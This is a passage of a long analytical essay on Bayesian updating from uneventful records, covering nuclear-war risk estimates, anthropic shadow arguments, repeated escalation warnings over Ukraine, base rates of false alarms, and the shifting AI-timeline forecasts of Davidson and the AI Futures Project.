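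The reply is that each newly discovered incident also shows that dangerous occasions were more common than anyone had assumed. Both points are right, and they concern different factors in the yearly risk. Let c be the chance that a year contains a serious crisis, and w the chance that such a crisis ends in nuclear war. If war comes only through a crisis, the yearly risk is c × w. Suppose an observer starts with no idea of either number and applies Laplace's rule to both, using 81 years that include N years of crisis and no war. The estimates are then (N + 1)/83 for c and 1/(N + 2) for w.

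| Crisis years known | Chance of a crisis per year | Chance that a crisis ends in war | Chance of war per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 50% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 33% | 0.80% |
| 5 | 7.2% | 14% | 1.03% |
| 10 | 13% | 8.3% | 1.10% |
| 20 | 25% | 4.5% | 1.15% |

As the list of crises gets longer, each crisis looks safer but the overall risk still rises, though never to more than twice what it would be with no crises at all. Discoveries after the first few barely change the overall risk, which is somewhat reassuring because the list is surely incomplete. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who found several incidents in American archives, thought they were probably a small fraction of the total, and other nuclear powers reveal less than the United States does.

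The result depends on knowing almost nothing about w beforehand. In the Concorde case, engineers could have estimated from other aircraft how often leaking fuel catches fire, so every burst tire would have added to the estimated risk. If an analyst could set w at 10% on equally good grounds, twenty crisis years would imply a risk of 2.5% a year, more than double the figure in the table. Hellman suggests studying the untested steps through war games that ended badly and past failures of non-nuclear deterrence, such as the start of the First World War. These provide much weaker evidence than data on fuel fires, partly because officers playing a war game know that nobody will die.

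Incidents become famous because somebody was willing to go ahead, so estimating w from how the people in a single incident were divided will also tend to make it too high. In 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an American general's order that risked a clash with Russian troops, saying, "Sir, I'm not starting World War III for you." Since one of the two generals was willing to take the risk, Hellman offers 50% as a first rough estimate of the chance that the other would have agreed, and he reasons similarly to about 25% for the submarine. But if both generals had thought the order foolish, nobody would have given it and historians would have had nothing to record.

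Hellman's lower bound on the risk also depends on w. He argues that 0.1% a year is too low because, at one crisis on the scale of 1962 every 66 years, there would be about 15 in a thousand years, and at least one would probably end in war. This is true only if each crisis has more than about a 4.5% chance of ending in war. At Bundy's 1%, 15 crises would produce a war only 14% of the time. Hellman has decent reasons for rejecting Bundy's figure, but the absence of nuclear war since 1945 gives no support for rejecting it.

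### Whether one rate fits the whole period

A constant yearly rate is a simplification. Hellman thinks the worst month of 1962 probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. He still uses a constant rate because nobody can say when the next such month will come. That seems reasonable for a forecast covering several decades, but it is a poor choice for the next few weeks, since a forecaster can see whether a crisis is under way.

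The bigger difficulty is that the absence of nuclear war limits only the total hazard over the whole period, not how it was distributed. Public estimates by the US government fell from 10% a year at the start of the Cold War to between 0.5% and 2% in the 1960s and 1970s, and then to 0.1% in the 1980s. Suppose the true risk followed roughly that pattern, with no risk until the first Soviet test in 1949, then 10% a year for five years, 1% for 25 years and 0.1% for 47 years. The chance of no war would then have been 44%, the same as for 81 years at a constant 1%. The record is equally likely under both histories, but the risk for 2027 is 0.1% under the first and 1% under the second.

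The danger may also have grown. Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025) describes weakening restraints on the spread of nuclear weapons. Its examples include American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities, a defence pact between Saudi Arabia and nuclear-armed Pakistan, and states reconsidering whether to acquire nuclear weapons of their own. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a major conventional war between two nuclear-armed states as a realistic possibility. Such a war would be a far more direct route to nuclear war than existed in most years since 1945.

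If conditions have changed, the older quiet years deserve less weight. Discarding every year before 2022 would be too extreme, since the weapons, the fear of retaliation and most of the governments are the same. It would also leave only five quiet years, which are compatible at the 5% level with any constant rate up to 45% a year. Counting each year before 2022 as half a year would leave an effective record of 43 years and raise the rule-of-three limit from 3.7% to about 7%. The observer with a b of 50 would then estimate 1.1% a year instead of 0.76%. Both the half weight and the usual full weight are guesses.

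### The view from the survivors

Some people argue that the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is no evidence about the risk, because if a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to notice. The blog post *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013) describes this as an occasional reply to the claim that mutually assured destruction worked. According to this reply, the Cold War was an experiment in which peace was the only result anyone could observe.

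Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They were mainly concerned with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions, though they list nuclear war among the threats to human existence. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happens in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among histories that still contain people at the end, the share with a catastrophe in them is

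PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

With P at 50% and Q at 10%, this comes to 1/11, or about 9%. Survivors who estimated the risk from their own past would get 9% when it was actually 50%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. As Q falls towards zero, the factor grows without limit. The paper concludes that people should have "no confidence" in history-based estimates of the risk from events certain to cause extinction. It calls the region of unobservable disasters the anthropic shadow.

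*Anthropics made easy?* uses Bayes' theorem to object that survival was more probable if the Cold War was safe than if it was dangerous, so surviving must raise the probability that it was safe. It grants that survivors are certain to find that they survived. But that certainty is conditional on their having survived, and estimating the risk also requires considering how likely survival was. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* also rejects the Cold War version of the anthropic shadow argument.

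Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, identifies the error in the factor of 5.5. He supposes that a giant eruption occurs before each generation with probability P, and that life survives each eruption with a known probability Q. Jack, who lives many generations later, estimates P from the geological record. Thomas argues that two effects cancel out. Life's survival to Jack's time is evidence that eruptions are rare. But given that life survived, the eruptions in the record are evidence of a higher true rate than the record shows, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe.

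The cancelling is exact, as a small example shows. Suppose there are 11 generations, one survived eruption and a Q of 10%, and compare a P of 1/2 with a P of 1/11. Surviving all 11 generations favours the lower P by 281 to 1. Finding one eruption, given survival, favours the higher P by 3.9 to 1. Together they favour the lower P by 72 to 1. Jack would get exactly the same ratio from a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses, where nobody's survival depended on the result.

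Thomas also introduces Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. She could therefore have discovered a fatal eruption on Earth, while Jack could not, yet they know the same facts about Earth's history. Thomas sees no reason why "I am Jack" should bear on how often volcanoes erupt. He compares this with a researcher who studies only people aged 100 and finds that none has died of a heart attack. The finding is worthless if she recruited them at 100, but good evidence about their health if she picked them at random when they were young. Humanity's record may be more like that of the people picked when young.

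Thomas's argument relies on one contestable principle, that people should match their credence to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers there will be. He expects resistance to this, but rejecting the principle to keep the anthropic shadow has a serious drawback. Someone tossing an ordinary coin would first have to consider whether heads might lead to a larger population.

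Nuclear war fits the argument poorly because it would probably leave survivors, who would know that it had happened. Estimates of the death toll from an all-out exchange range from hundreds of millions killed directly to perhaps a few billion once famine is included. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, another critical essay, notes that the supposed bias grows as the chance of survival falls, so it should be small when most people would survive.

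Someone who accepts the shadow in full compares only the histories that observers could look back on, and gives a history that includes a war a fraction Q of its normal weight. Without this correction, 81 years without a nuclear war favour a rate of 1% a year over 5% by 28 to 1.

| Share of observers left after a war (Q) | Odds for 1% a year over 5% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 28 to 1 |
| 90% | 27 to 1 |
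| 50% | 20 to 1 |
| 10% | 6.5 to 1 |
| 0% | 1 to 1 |

One participant in *nuclear war anthropics* suggests that the relevant share could be much smaller than the share of people who survive, because survivors would have fewer universities and less time for such questions. The participant guesses that a war that killed a billion people would leave a tenth as many people interested in the subject. Even with that figure, the years without nuclear war would favour the lower rate by 6.5 to 1.

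Near misses offer a rough check on whether the shadow has affected the record. Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's three authors, reasoned in an interview that if selection were strong, survivors should find few near misses from the years when arsenals were largest, because most histories that came close to war then would have left no survivors. He found roughly the opposite, which he called "weirdly reassuring". This is weak evidence, because larger arsenals on high alert also create more chances for accidents and more records for historians to find.

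## Repeated warnings and earlier false alarms

Estimates of the risk of nuclear war usually give a chance per year, but since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, people have also argued about the risk of particular decisions. When the United States considered sending Ukraine a more powerful weapon, some people warned that Russia might respond with a nuclear strike. The weapons arrived, no strike followed, and people gave similar warnings about the next weapon. By September 2024, according to The Nation (2024), some Western commentators and the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had concluded that the United States could do almost anything without worrying about escalation.

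The blogger Scott Alexander disputes that conclusion in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 mg and 500 mg, with the same result. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that anyone who warns of a danger early enough to be useful will probably be wrong several times first, so "maybe this will happen now" should not count as a failed prediction.

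### What three quiet steps are worth

Alexander applies this to three American weapons: HIMARS rocket launchers, ATACMS missiles and F-16 fighters. He compares the hypothesis that each new weapon carries a 2% chance of Vladimir Putin using a tactical nuclear weapon with the hypothesis that the chance is zero. Under the first hypothesis, the probability that none of the three leads to nuclear use is 0.98³, or about 0.94, so someone who began with even odds should now favour the second by only 51.5 to 48.5.

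It would take about 114 quiet steps for the evidence to favour the harmless view by ten to one, since 0.98¹¹⁴ is 0.10. If the dangerous view were true, there would be a 90% chance of a nuclear strike during those steps, so nobody can safely collect that much evidence by sending weapons and waiting.

The table shows how the result changes if the person warning claimed a risk higher than 2%, again starting from even odds between that forecast and a rival forecast of zero risk.

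| Risk claimed for each step | Credence after three quiet steps | Quiet steps needed for ten to one against |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 114 |
| 5% | 46% | 45 |
| 20% | 34% | 11 |
| 50% | 11% | 4 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1 |

People who warn of nuclear war seldom give a probability such as 2%. They say that a step could start a world war, and listeners guess the probability. Experts do this too. *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* cites a 2023 report in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, judged further deliberate nuclear escalation by Russia to be highly plausible. A reader could take that to mean 5% or 50%. Alexander is therefore right about people who meant 2%, but he is generous in assuming that most of them did.

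ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine* describes an American intelligence assessment from September 2022, which the journalist Bob Woodward revealed in his book *War*. The assessment gave a 50% chance that Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in the city of Kherson. The Russians withdrew that November without being surrounded, so the lack of a nuclear strike is almost no evidence against the 50% estimate.

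Other accounts leave out the condition. In *ALL THE PRESIDENTS MEN*, a book excerpt, Woodward describes an estimate that rose from about 5% to 10% and then to "a coin flip". The summary of Kühn (2026), *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis*, puts the assessed likelihood of Russian nuclear use that autumn at "fifty percent or higher" and says parts of the story remain contested. If 50% was the overall chance for that autumn, the fact that Russia used no nuclear weapon favours a rival forecast of 1% by about two to one. But American officials had urged Moscow not to use the weapons, which may have lowered the risk, as the repairs did before 2000.

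### Hidden thresholds and fixed risks

Suppose the drug's unknown fatal dose is equally likely to be anywhere up to 1,000 mg. The first 100 mg then carries a 10% risk of death. If the patient survives 500 mg, the fatal dose must be between 500 and 1,000 mg, so the next 100 mg carries a 20% risk. Alexander's patient also raises the dose by a larger amount each time, so the four doses of 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 mg carry risks of 10%, 17%, 33% and 100%. The patient's only evidence against the doctor is having survived the first three doses, which had a 50% chance of happening.

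How the risk changes depends on where the threshold is likely to be. Suppose instead that the fatal dose lies between 100 and 10,000 mg, and that each doubling of the dose is equally likely to reach it. Going from 100 to 200 mg then carries a 15% risk. If the patient survives 500 mg, the risk is only 6% for another 100 mg but 23% for doubling the dose to 1,000 mg. So after a safe step, the next can be more or less dangerous, depending on its size.

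Alexander contrasts the drug case with that of a pundit he calls Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. He sees no reason for the chance of this to rise with each election until it becomes certain. The risk is fixed per period, so an observer should start with some estimate and lower it as elections pass safely.

His argument describes a threshold, but his calculation for Ukraine uses a fixed risk of 2% per weapon. The table compares the two for an observer who starts with a 50% credence that the danger is real. In the threshold version, if the danger is real, exactly one of the next 50 steps would trigger a strike, and each step is equally likely to be the one.

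| Quiet steps | Fixed risk: danger is real | Fixed risk: next step | Threshold: danger is real | Threshold: next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 48.5% | 0.97% | 48.5% | 1.03% |
| 25 | 38% | 0.75% | 33% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 31% | 0.62% | 17% | 1.7% |

The two versions hardly differ after three weapons, so Alexander's figure holds either way, but they differ a great deal after 40. As with the letter in the desk, an observer who believes in a threshold should grow more confident that the danger isn't real but more wary of the next step.

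The two also differ on repeated shipments. A second shipment of missiles that Russia has already tolerated adds no risk if Russia has a fixed threshold, but it is as dangerous as the first if every shipment carries its own 2% risk.

### Whether the threshold is near

Alexander defends his assumption that there is a threshold by pointing out that some act, such as a nuclear attack on Moscow, would obviously start a world war. Readers of the essay objected that the existence of a threshold doesn't justify warning about every smaller step. Enough water will poison a person, for example, but that is no reason to warn anyone about a glass of it. The warning depends on the chance that the threshold lies among the steps someone actually proposes to take, which is the 50% at the top of the table. Alexander gives no evidence for that figure, and he admits that he doesn't "actually know anything about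 Ukraine".

*Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023) gives some evidence of where Russia's threshold for nuclear use might lie. Russian doctrine treats an attack on the country's nuclear forces, or a large-scale conventional attack, as a threat to its existence. It is vague about lesser setbacks and does not specify what would trigger the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Russian leaders had threatened "judgment day" over an attack on Crimea, and American officials thought that Putin might use unconventional weapons if his army faced sudden collapse. If the threshold most likely lies at one of these points, most of the risk came from events that had not occurred when the paper appeared, and the earlier deliveries of rockets and aircraft carried little. The lack of escalation after those deliveries is therefore weak evidence about what Russia would do if it were losing.

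The same paper calls the American approach "learning by doing". Washington took a small step, waited to see how Russia reacted, and took another if nothing happened. The paper warns that even with this seemingly prudent approach, leaders can infer too much from early successes, because the threshold is fuzzy and can move. Washington had also limited the scope and pace of its deliveries because of Russia's threats, so the uneventful record comes from cautious steps. That record is some evidence about whether another cautious step would be safe, but much weaker evidence about whether the United States could have sent everything in the first month.

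The National Interest's *The Perils Of Escalation With Russia Are Still Very Real* argues that crossing a red line does not show that Moscow was bluffing. Repeated provocations could build pressure on Russian leaders until they act to restore their credibility. This is possible, but it is an additional assumption, and the opposite is about as plausible, since leaders can get used to each new weapon before the next one arrives. Anyone who believes that pressure is mounting should name an interim sign of it, such as Russia moving warheads out of storage.

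Alexander also writes that, because nobody except perhaps Putin knows where the line is, "it's always reasonable to be cautious". That is too strong, because although a 1% risk of nuclear use is serious, refusing Ukraine a weapon has risks too, including a higher chance that it loses territory or that Russia attacks another neighbour. The updating rule estimates the risk of escalation after three quiet steps, but whether the fourth step is worth taking also depends on the harm likely to follow from not taking it, just as the doctor's advice should depend on what the patient will die of without the drug.

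### Losing trust in someone who keeps warning

After a string of false alarms, an observer can lower their estimate of the danger or stop listening to the person who raised the alarms. Alexander uses the example of Penny to show the difference. Suppose you put the chance of dictatorship at 0.00001% per term and Penny puts it at 90%. If you think the two of you are equally likely to be right, your combined estimate is 45%. After three terms without a dictatorship, the odds are about a thousand to one against Penny's view, and your estimate should fall to 0.09%. If Penny had said 2%, those three terms would have barely damaged her credibility.

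In both cases the estimate falls back towards, but not below, what you believed before Penny spoke. Alexander thinks he once got this wrong. Republicans had claimed in 2020 and 2022 that President Joe Biden had dementia, and Biden's public performances seemed to refute them. When they repeated the claim in 2024, Alexander dismissed it because they had already discredited themselves. But by his figures, a man of Biden's age has about a 4% chance of developing dementia each year, so after two years without revisiting the question, he should have put the chance at about 8%. The earlier false claims were a good reason to ignore the people making them, but the ordinary risk of dementia kept accumulating.

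Honest people who warn at low probabilities will also have bad records. Someone who warns whenever the risk reaches 2% should expect about 49 false alarms for every true one. The chance that 49 such warnings in a row pass without a disaster is 37%, so a list of them does not show that the warner is badly calibrated. To show that, a critic would need to compare the record with any probabilities the warner gave.

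The warnings about Ukraine are also hard to assess because the loudest come from people who gain if others believe them. Sanders (2026) reports in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* that Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, wrote in November 2026 that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia "considers the possibility of launching a nuclear strike". Medvedev added that Russia weighs all factors and keeps its response proportionate, so his statement is equally consistent with a strike and with no strike.

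If Russian officials would make such threats whether or not they meant them, the threats have a Bayes factor of 1 and should not raise anyone's estimate of the risk. Russia's failure to carry them out should not lower that estimate either, because an observer who ignored the threats from the start has no increase to reverse. The risk has to be judged from other evidence, such as how badly the war is going for Russia. Commentators who treat each ignored threat as proof of safety are still assuming that the threats show where Russia's red lines are.

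### Other people's false alarms

The failed warnings discussed so far were about the same danger, but critics of a new fear often point to old fears about something else. The blogger algon33 mentions in *The Doomers Were Right* that the computer scientist Yann LeCun compared fears of AI to past fears of coffee. Alexander rejects such arguments because everybody already knew that some alarms are false, so one more example adds nothing.

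A false alarm isn't evidence of how often alarms are false if the speaker picked it because it was false. Suppose one hypothesis is that 90% of alarms about new technology are false, and another is that 50% are. A false alarm drawn at random from a complete list would favour the first by 1.8 to 1. A false alarm that someone went looking for favours neither, because they would have found one in either case. The same applies to stories picked to support the reply that experts sometimes dismiss real possibilities. One such story is that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine", and Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day.

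A defender of the coffee argument can answer that the example represents a long record of warnings, which can provide a base rate. This is a better argument, but it requires a list of warnings compiled without regard to how they turned out, and a fixed rule for deciding whether a warning came true.

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about the history of industry, comes closer to such a list in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He finds no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation before the First World War. British intellectuals worried in the 1860s about running out of coal, but the public took little notice. Since 1918 he finds a series of such fears: war with ever more powerful weapons, nuclear explosions, worldwide fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, global warming and now AI. He writes that people give an apocalypse "about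 twenty or thirty years to arrive", and that most then lose interest without anyone having refuted the argument.

None of the eight fears before AI has ended civilisation. After zero out of eight, Laplace's rule gives the ninth a 10% chance, and even a true rate of 31% would produce eight misses in a row 5% of the time. Explosions, fallout and nuclear winter are not three independent misses, because all of them depend on a nuclear war and none has happened. Nuclear weapons still exist and the planet is still warming, so several of the eight remain possible. By Landau-Taylor's own account, wealthy countries dealt with pollution by requiring filters and waste treatment in the 1970s, so people partly prevented that disaster.

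The score also depends on what counts as the event. In the early 1930s Stanley Baldwin, a British statesman, told parliament that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Landau-Taylor estimates that the Second World War killed around 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War. Baldwin was wrong that civilisation would end, but he was right that a terrible war with bombed cities was coming. A list that records only his error makes people who warn of disaster look more foolish than they were.

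algon33 makes a similar point about milder fears. People warned that television would ruin serious reading, that coffee houses would breed revolution, that machines would put textile workers out of work and that books would weaken memory. The post argues that all four things happened, though the damage was smaller than people had feared and the benefits were larger. The case is strong for the textile workers and rather loose for television, where the post offers no evidence. Still, these are the examples that critics usually choose to show that such fears are silly, and at least some of them were partly right.

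The most systematic attempt to count false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report. They collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that governments regulated a harmless or trivial risk, then checked each against the scientific literature. Only four met their definition of a false alarm: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, which damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. For another third, the evidence was still unsettled.

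Under their strict definition, a false alarm had to have led to regulation, and later research had to show with at least "high confidence" that the feared risk was absent. The supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer does not qualify, because no government acted on it. A critic writing for Cambridge Network objects that the regulation requirement excludes most of the scares that campaigners promote, and that "high confidence" was the authors' own judgement. Both objections are fair. If we set aside the unsettled third and compare the four false alarms only with the real risks, about 12% were false. If we also count every remaining case as a false alarm, the share rises to about half. Neither figure measures how often warnings in general prove false, because the 88 cases came from critics looking for overreaction.

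| Past warnings | What counts as coming true | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fears described in Palladium | The end of civilisation | None so far |
| The same eight | Tens of millions of deaths from the feared cause | At least one |
| Four fears described by algon33 | The change people warned of | Four, on the post's reading |
| The same four | The ruin of society | None |
| 88 alleged false alarms checked by Hansen and Tickner | Good evidence of a real risk | About a third, with another third unsettled |

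The first row is the most relevant to a claim that civilisation will end, and it justifies starting with a low probability. The other rows matter more for a claim that a technology will do serious harm, where the starting probability should be much higher. Critics are wrong to dismiss moderate predictions because extreme ones failed. People who warn of catastrophe make a related mistake when they cite real but limited harms as support for predictions of collapse.

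Landau-Taylor himself says that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits, which is still possible when starting from a base rate. Suppose past cases suggest that 5% of warnings of a certain kind come true, and the specific evidence for a new one is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The probability that the new warning is right should then be 34%. Someone who started from 0.5%, after adding many obscure prophecies to the list, would arrive at just under 5% from the same evidence.

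## Forecasts of human-level AI and AI catastrophe

Fears about AI are the latest on Landau-Taylor's list, but researchers have forecast human-level AI since the field began. In a 1965 book, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of any work that a man can do. That same year, the British mathematician I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that before the century ended someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine", meaning one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Neither kind of machine had been built by its forecast date.

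Critics often cite Simon's forecast as a reason to distrust later ones. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original texts for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* and dates Simon's sentence to 1960, so the deadline may have been 1980. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. This defence seems weak, because comparative advantage depends on relative costs, and people would keep one in something even if machines could do every job better. Simon's claim about what machines could do had not come true by either deadline.

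Good hedged more than Simon. In 1959 he thought a useful artificial brain would more likely than not be built within a century, and guessed that, if so, it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 he guessed about 1994, give or take ten years. If his "more probable than not" in 1965 meant 60%, the forecast's failure by 2000 favours a rival who said 5% by only 2.4 to 1, whereas Simon's miss favours the same rival by 19 to 1 if his sentence meant 95%.

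The best-known failed forecasts also make the early experts look more uniformly optimistic than they were. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found so many errors in the article that the denial is believable. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years", so the absence of human-level AI could not contradict his forecast before 2477.

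The failed early forecasts did count against the theory behind them. Some of the first researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. In 1997, a computer that could do almost nothing else beat the world chess champion. An observer should have lost most of their confidence in that theory, but much less of their confidence that human-level AI would ever arrive.

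### How far belief in AI should have fallen

The writer Gwern Branwen used the bus problem to estimate that smaller fall. In a 2011 forum discussion, *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?*, he supposed that AI had a 90% chance of arriving between 2000 and 2100, spread evenly over those years. After eleven years without AI, the probability falls only to 89%, and after fifty years to 82%. As in the desk search, most of the fall comes near the end.

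By the same calculation, someone who in 1965 gave AI a 90% chance of arriving within a century, spread evenly over those years, should still have given it 88% in 1985, when Simon's twenty years ran out. If they had put all of the 90% on those twenty years, their estimate should have fallen to zero. Gwern concluded that AI's failure to appear should only slightly reduce someone's belief that it will arrive, unless they had been confident it would arrive early.

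Other participants asked what would happen with differently shaped forecasts, including one in which AI needs a series of breakthroughs. The table shows the chance that AI will ever arrive, which starts at 90% in 2000.

| No AI by | Even spread to 2100 | Constant hazard, average wait 50 years | Five breakthroughs in turn, 50 years in all | Bell curve centred on 2050, standard deviation 10 years |
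|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 86% | 83% | 88% | 90% |
| 2050 | 82% | 77% | 80% | 82% |
| 2070 | 73% | 69% | 61% | 17% |
| 2080 | 64% | 65% | 47% | 1% |

The four columns hardly differ until 2050. By 2080, someone whose forecast was a bell curve should have almost abandoned it, because it gave very little probability to a late arrival.

All these figures assume the 90%. Gwern's notes to the chapter by Falk and colleagues quote a different calculation by Muehlhauser and the researcher Anna Salamon, who imagined tossing a weighted coin every year to decide whether AI arrives. The chance of 56 years without AI is 0.3% if the yearly probability is 10%, but 57% if it is 1%. The record therefore makes very high yearly probabilities implausible. It barely helps to decide whether the average wait is 200 years or two million, since it favours the longer wait by only 1.3 to 1.

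### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used this reasoning to make a forecast. He imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and knew only how much effort had gone into the research and that it had not yet produced artificial general intelligence (AGI). He asked what that person should believe about when AGI would be developed. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

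Laplace's rule starts absurdly high here, as it did for nuclear war, and implies a 91% chance of success within the first ten years. Davidson therefore replaced its 50% chance for the first year with a first-trial probability of 1/N, taken from judgements about similar projects. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v)

Here v is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. It plays the same part as a in the gamma prior for nuclear war. With v equal to 1, the 70 years from 1956 to 2026 have these effects:

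| Chance of AGI in the first year | Yearly chance after 70 years without it | Chance given in 1956 to those 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 1.4% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 59% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 81% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 93% |

Seventy years without human-level AI cut an initial estimate of 1/2 for the annual chance of success to a thirty-sixth of its original size, but barely change an initial estimate of 1/300, which never implied quick success. Those years also favour the 1/300 starting point over Laplace's 1/2 by 58 to 1. They are therefore strong evidence against the most optimistic view of 1956, but very little evidence against a view that expected success to take a long time.

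Davidson preferred a chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100 of achieving AGI in the first year of research, with 1/300 as his central figure. One of his reasons was a list of 11 goals that scientific fields had set and achieved, in a median time of 75 years. He called all such arguments "fairly weak". With 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 came to 4%. It rose to 8% when he defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in all research to date, rather than as a year, and to 15% when he defined it as a fixed increase in computing power. Research and computing power were both growing fast, so the coming years would contain many trials. His weighted average was 8%.

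The method leaves out how close researchers are to the goal, as Davidson acknowledged. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term figures too high, since AI systems were then nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 the omission makes them far too low. Raising the probability of AGI within a year from 1/370 to 1/2 takes evidence about 370 times as likely if AGI is that close as if it is not. Recent results make a factor that large plausible. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. A year like that would be very unlikely if AGI were still centuries away. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point to be updated with other evidence, and it is now mainly of historical interest.

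### The moving dates of the AI Futures Project

In April 2025 a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence within a single year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median differ whenever a forecast has a long tail. If a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, the most likely year is 2027 and the median falls in 2029.

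In January 2026, newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project had pushed back its date. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said the articles contained substantial errors. Several had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which makes a forecast appear to move later even if nobody has changed their mind.

The group had moved its dates later, and it also checked the scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each measurable prediction with the outcome. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on a software engineering test had reached 74.5% by mid-2025, against a predicted 85%. Overall, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the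 events set in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

These are interim signs like those that could have shown by 1995 that von Foerster's curve was wrong, and the group deserves credit for publishing numbers that could count against its forecasts. The forecasts then moved earlier again.

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
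| Early 2026 | A company would sooner lose all its human programmers than its coding AI | Kokotajlo's median late 2029, Lifland's early 2030s |
| April 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027, according to all the authors |
| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

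The April change appeared in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their dates slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The large change came in November, after METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the 2027 scenario on that measure.

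These revisions look honest by the test for moved deadlines, because new measurements drove them, the dates moved in both directions, and each new forecast still ruled something out. But the November evidence counts against the model the group had been using. In August, even with its most bullish author's settings, that model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. If a rival model had given it a 20% chance, the evidence would favor that rival by at least 5 to 1.

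One of the group's methods still uses that model but discards every simulated future that does not match the new estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for AI that can replace the best researchers is February 2027. This method treats the surprise as evidence about which of the model's futures is happening and leaves out the chance that the model is wrong, much as the error range at Parkfield did. Simpler extrapolations avoid that problem and give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but all of them depend on fairly short trends. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and a figure near 1.3 would leave much less of the surprise to explain.

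### What a quiet 2027 would show

The table compares the November forecast with a rival forecast that gave a 5% chance that an AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027. The comparison is for an observer who started with equal credence in both forecasts and then saw 2027 end without any AI reaching that milestone.

| Chance given to arrival before 2028 | Chance of a quiet 2027 | Odds lost to the 5% rival | Credence afterwards |
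|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.65 | 1.5 to 1 | 41% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.9 to 1 | 34% |
| 65% | 0.35 | 2.7 to 1 | 27% |

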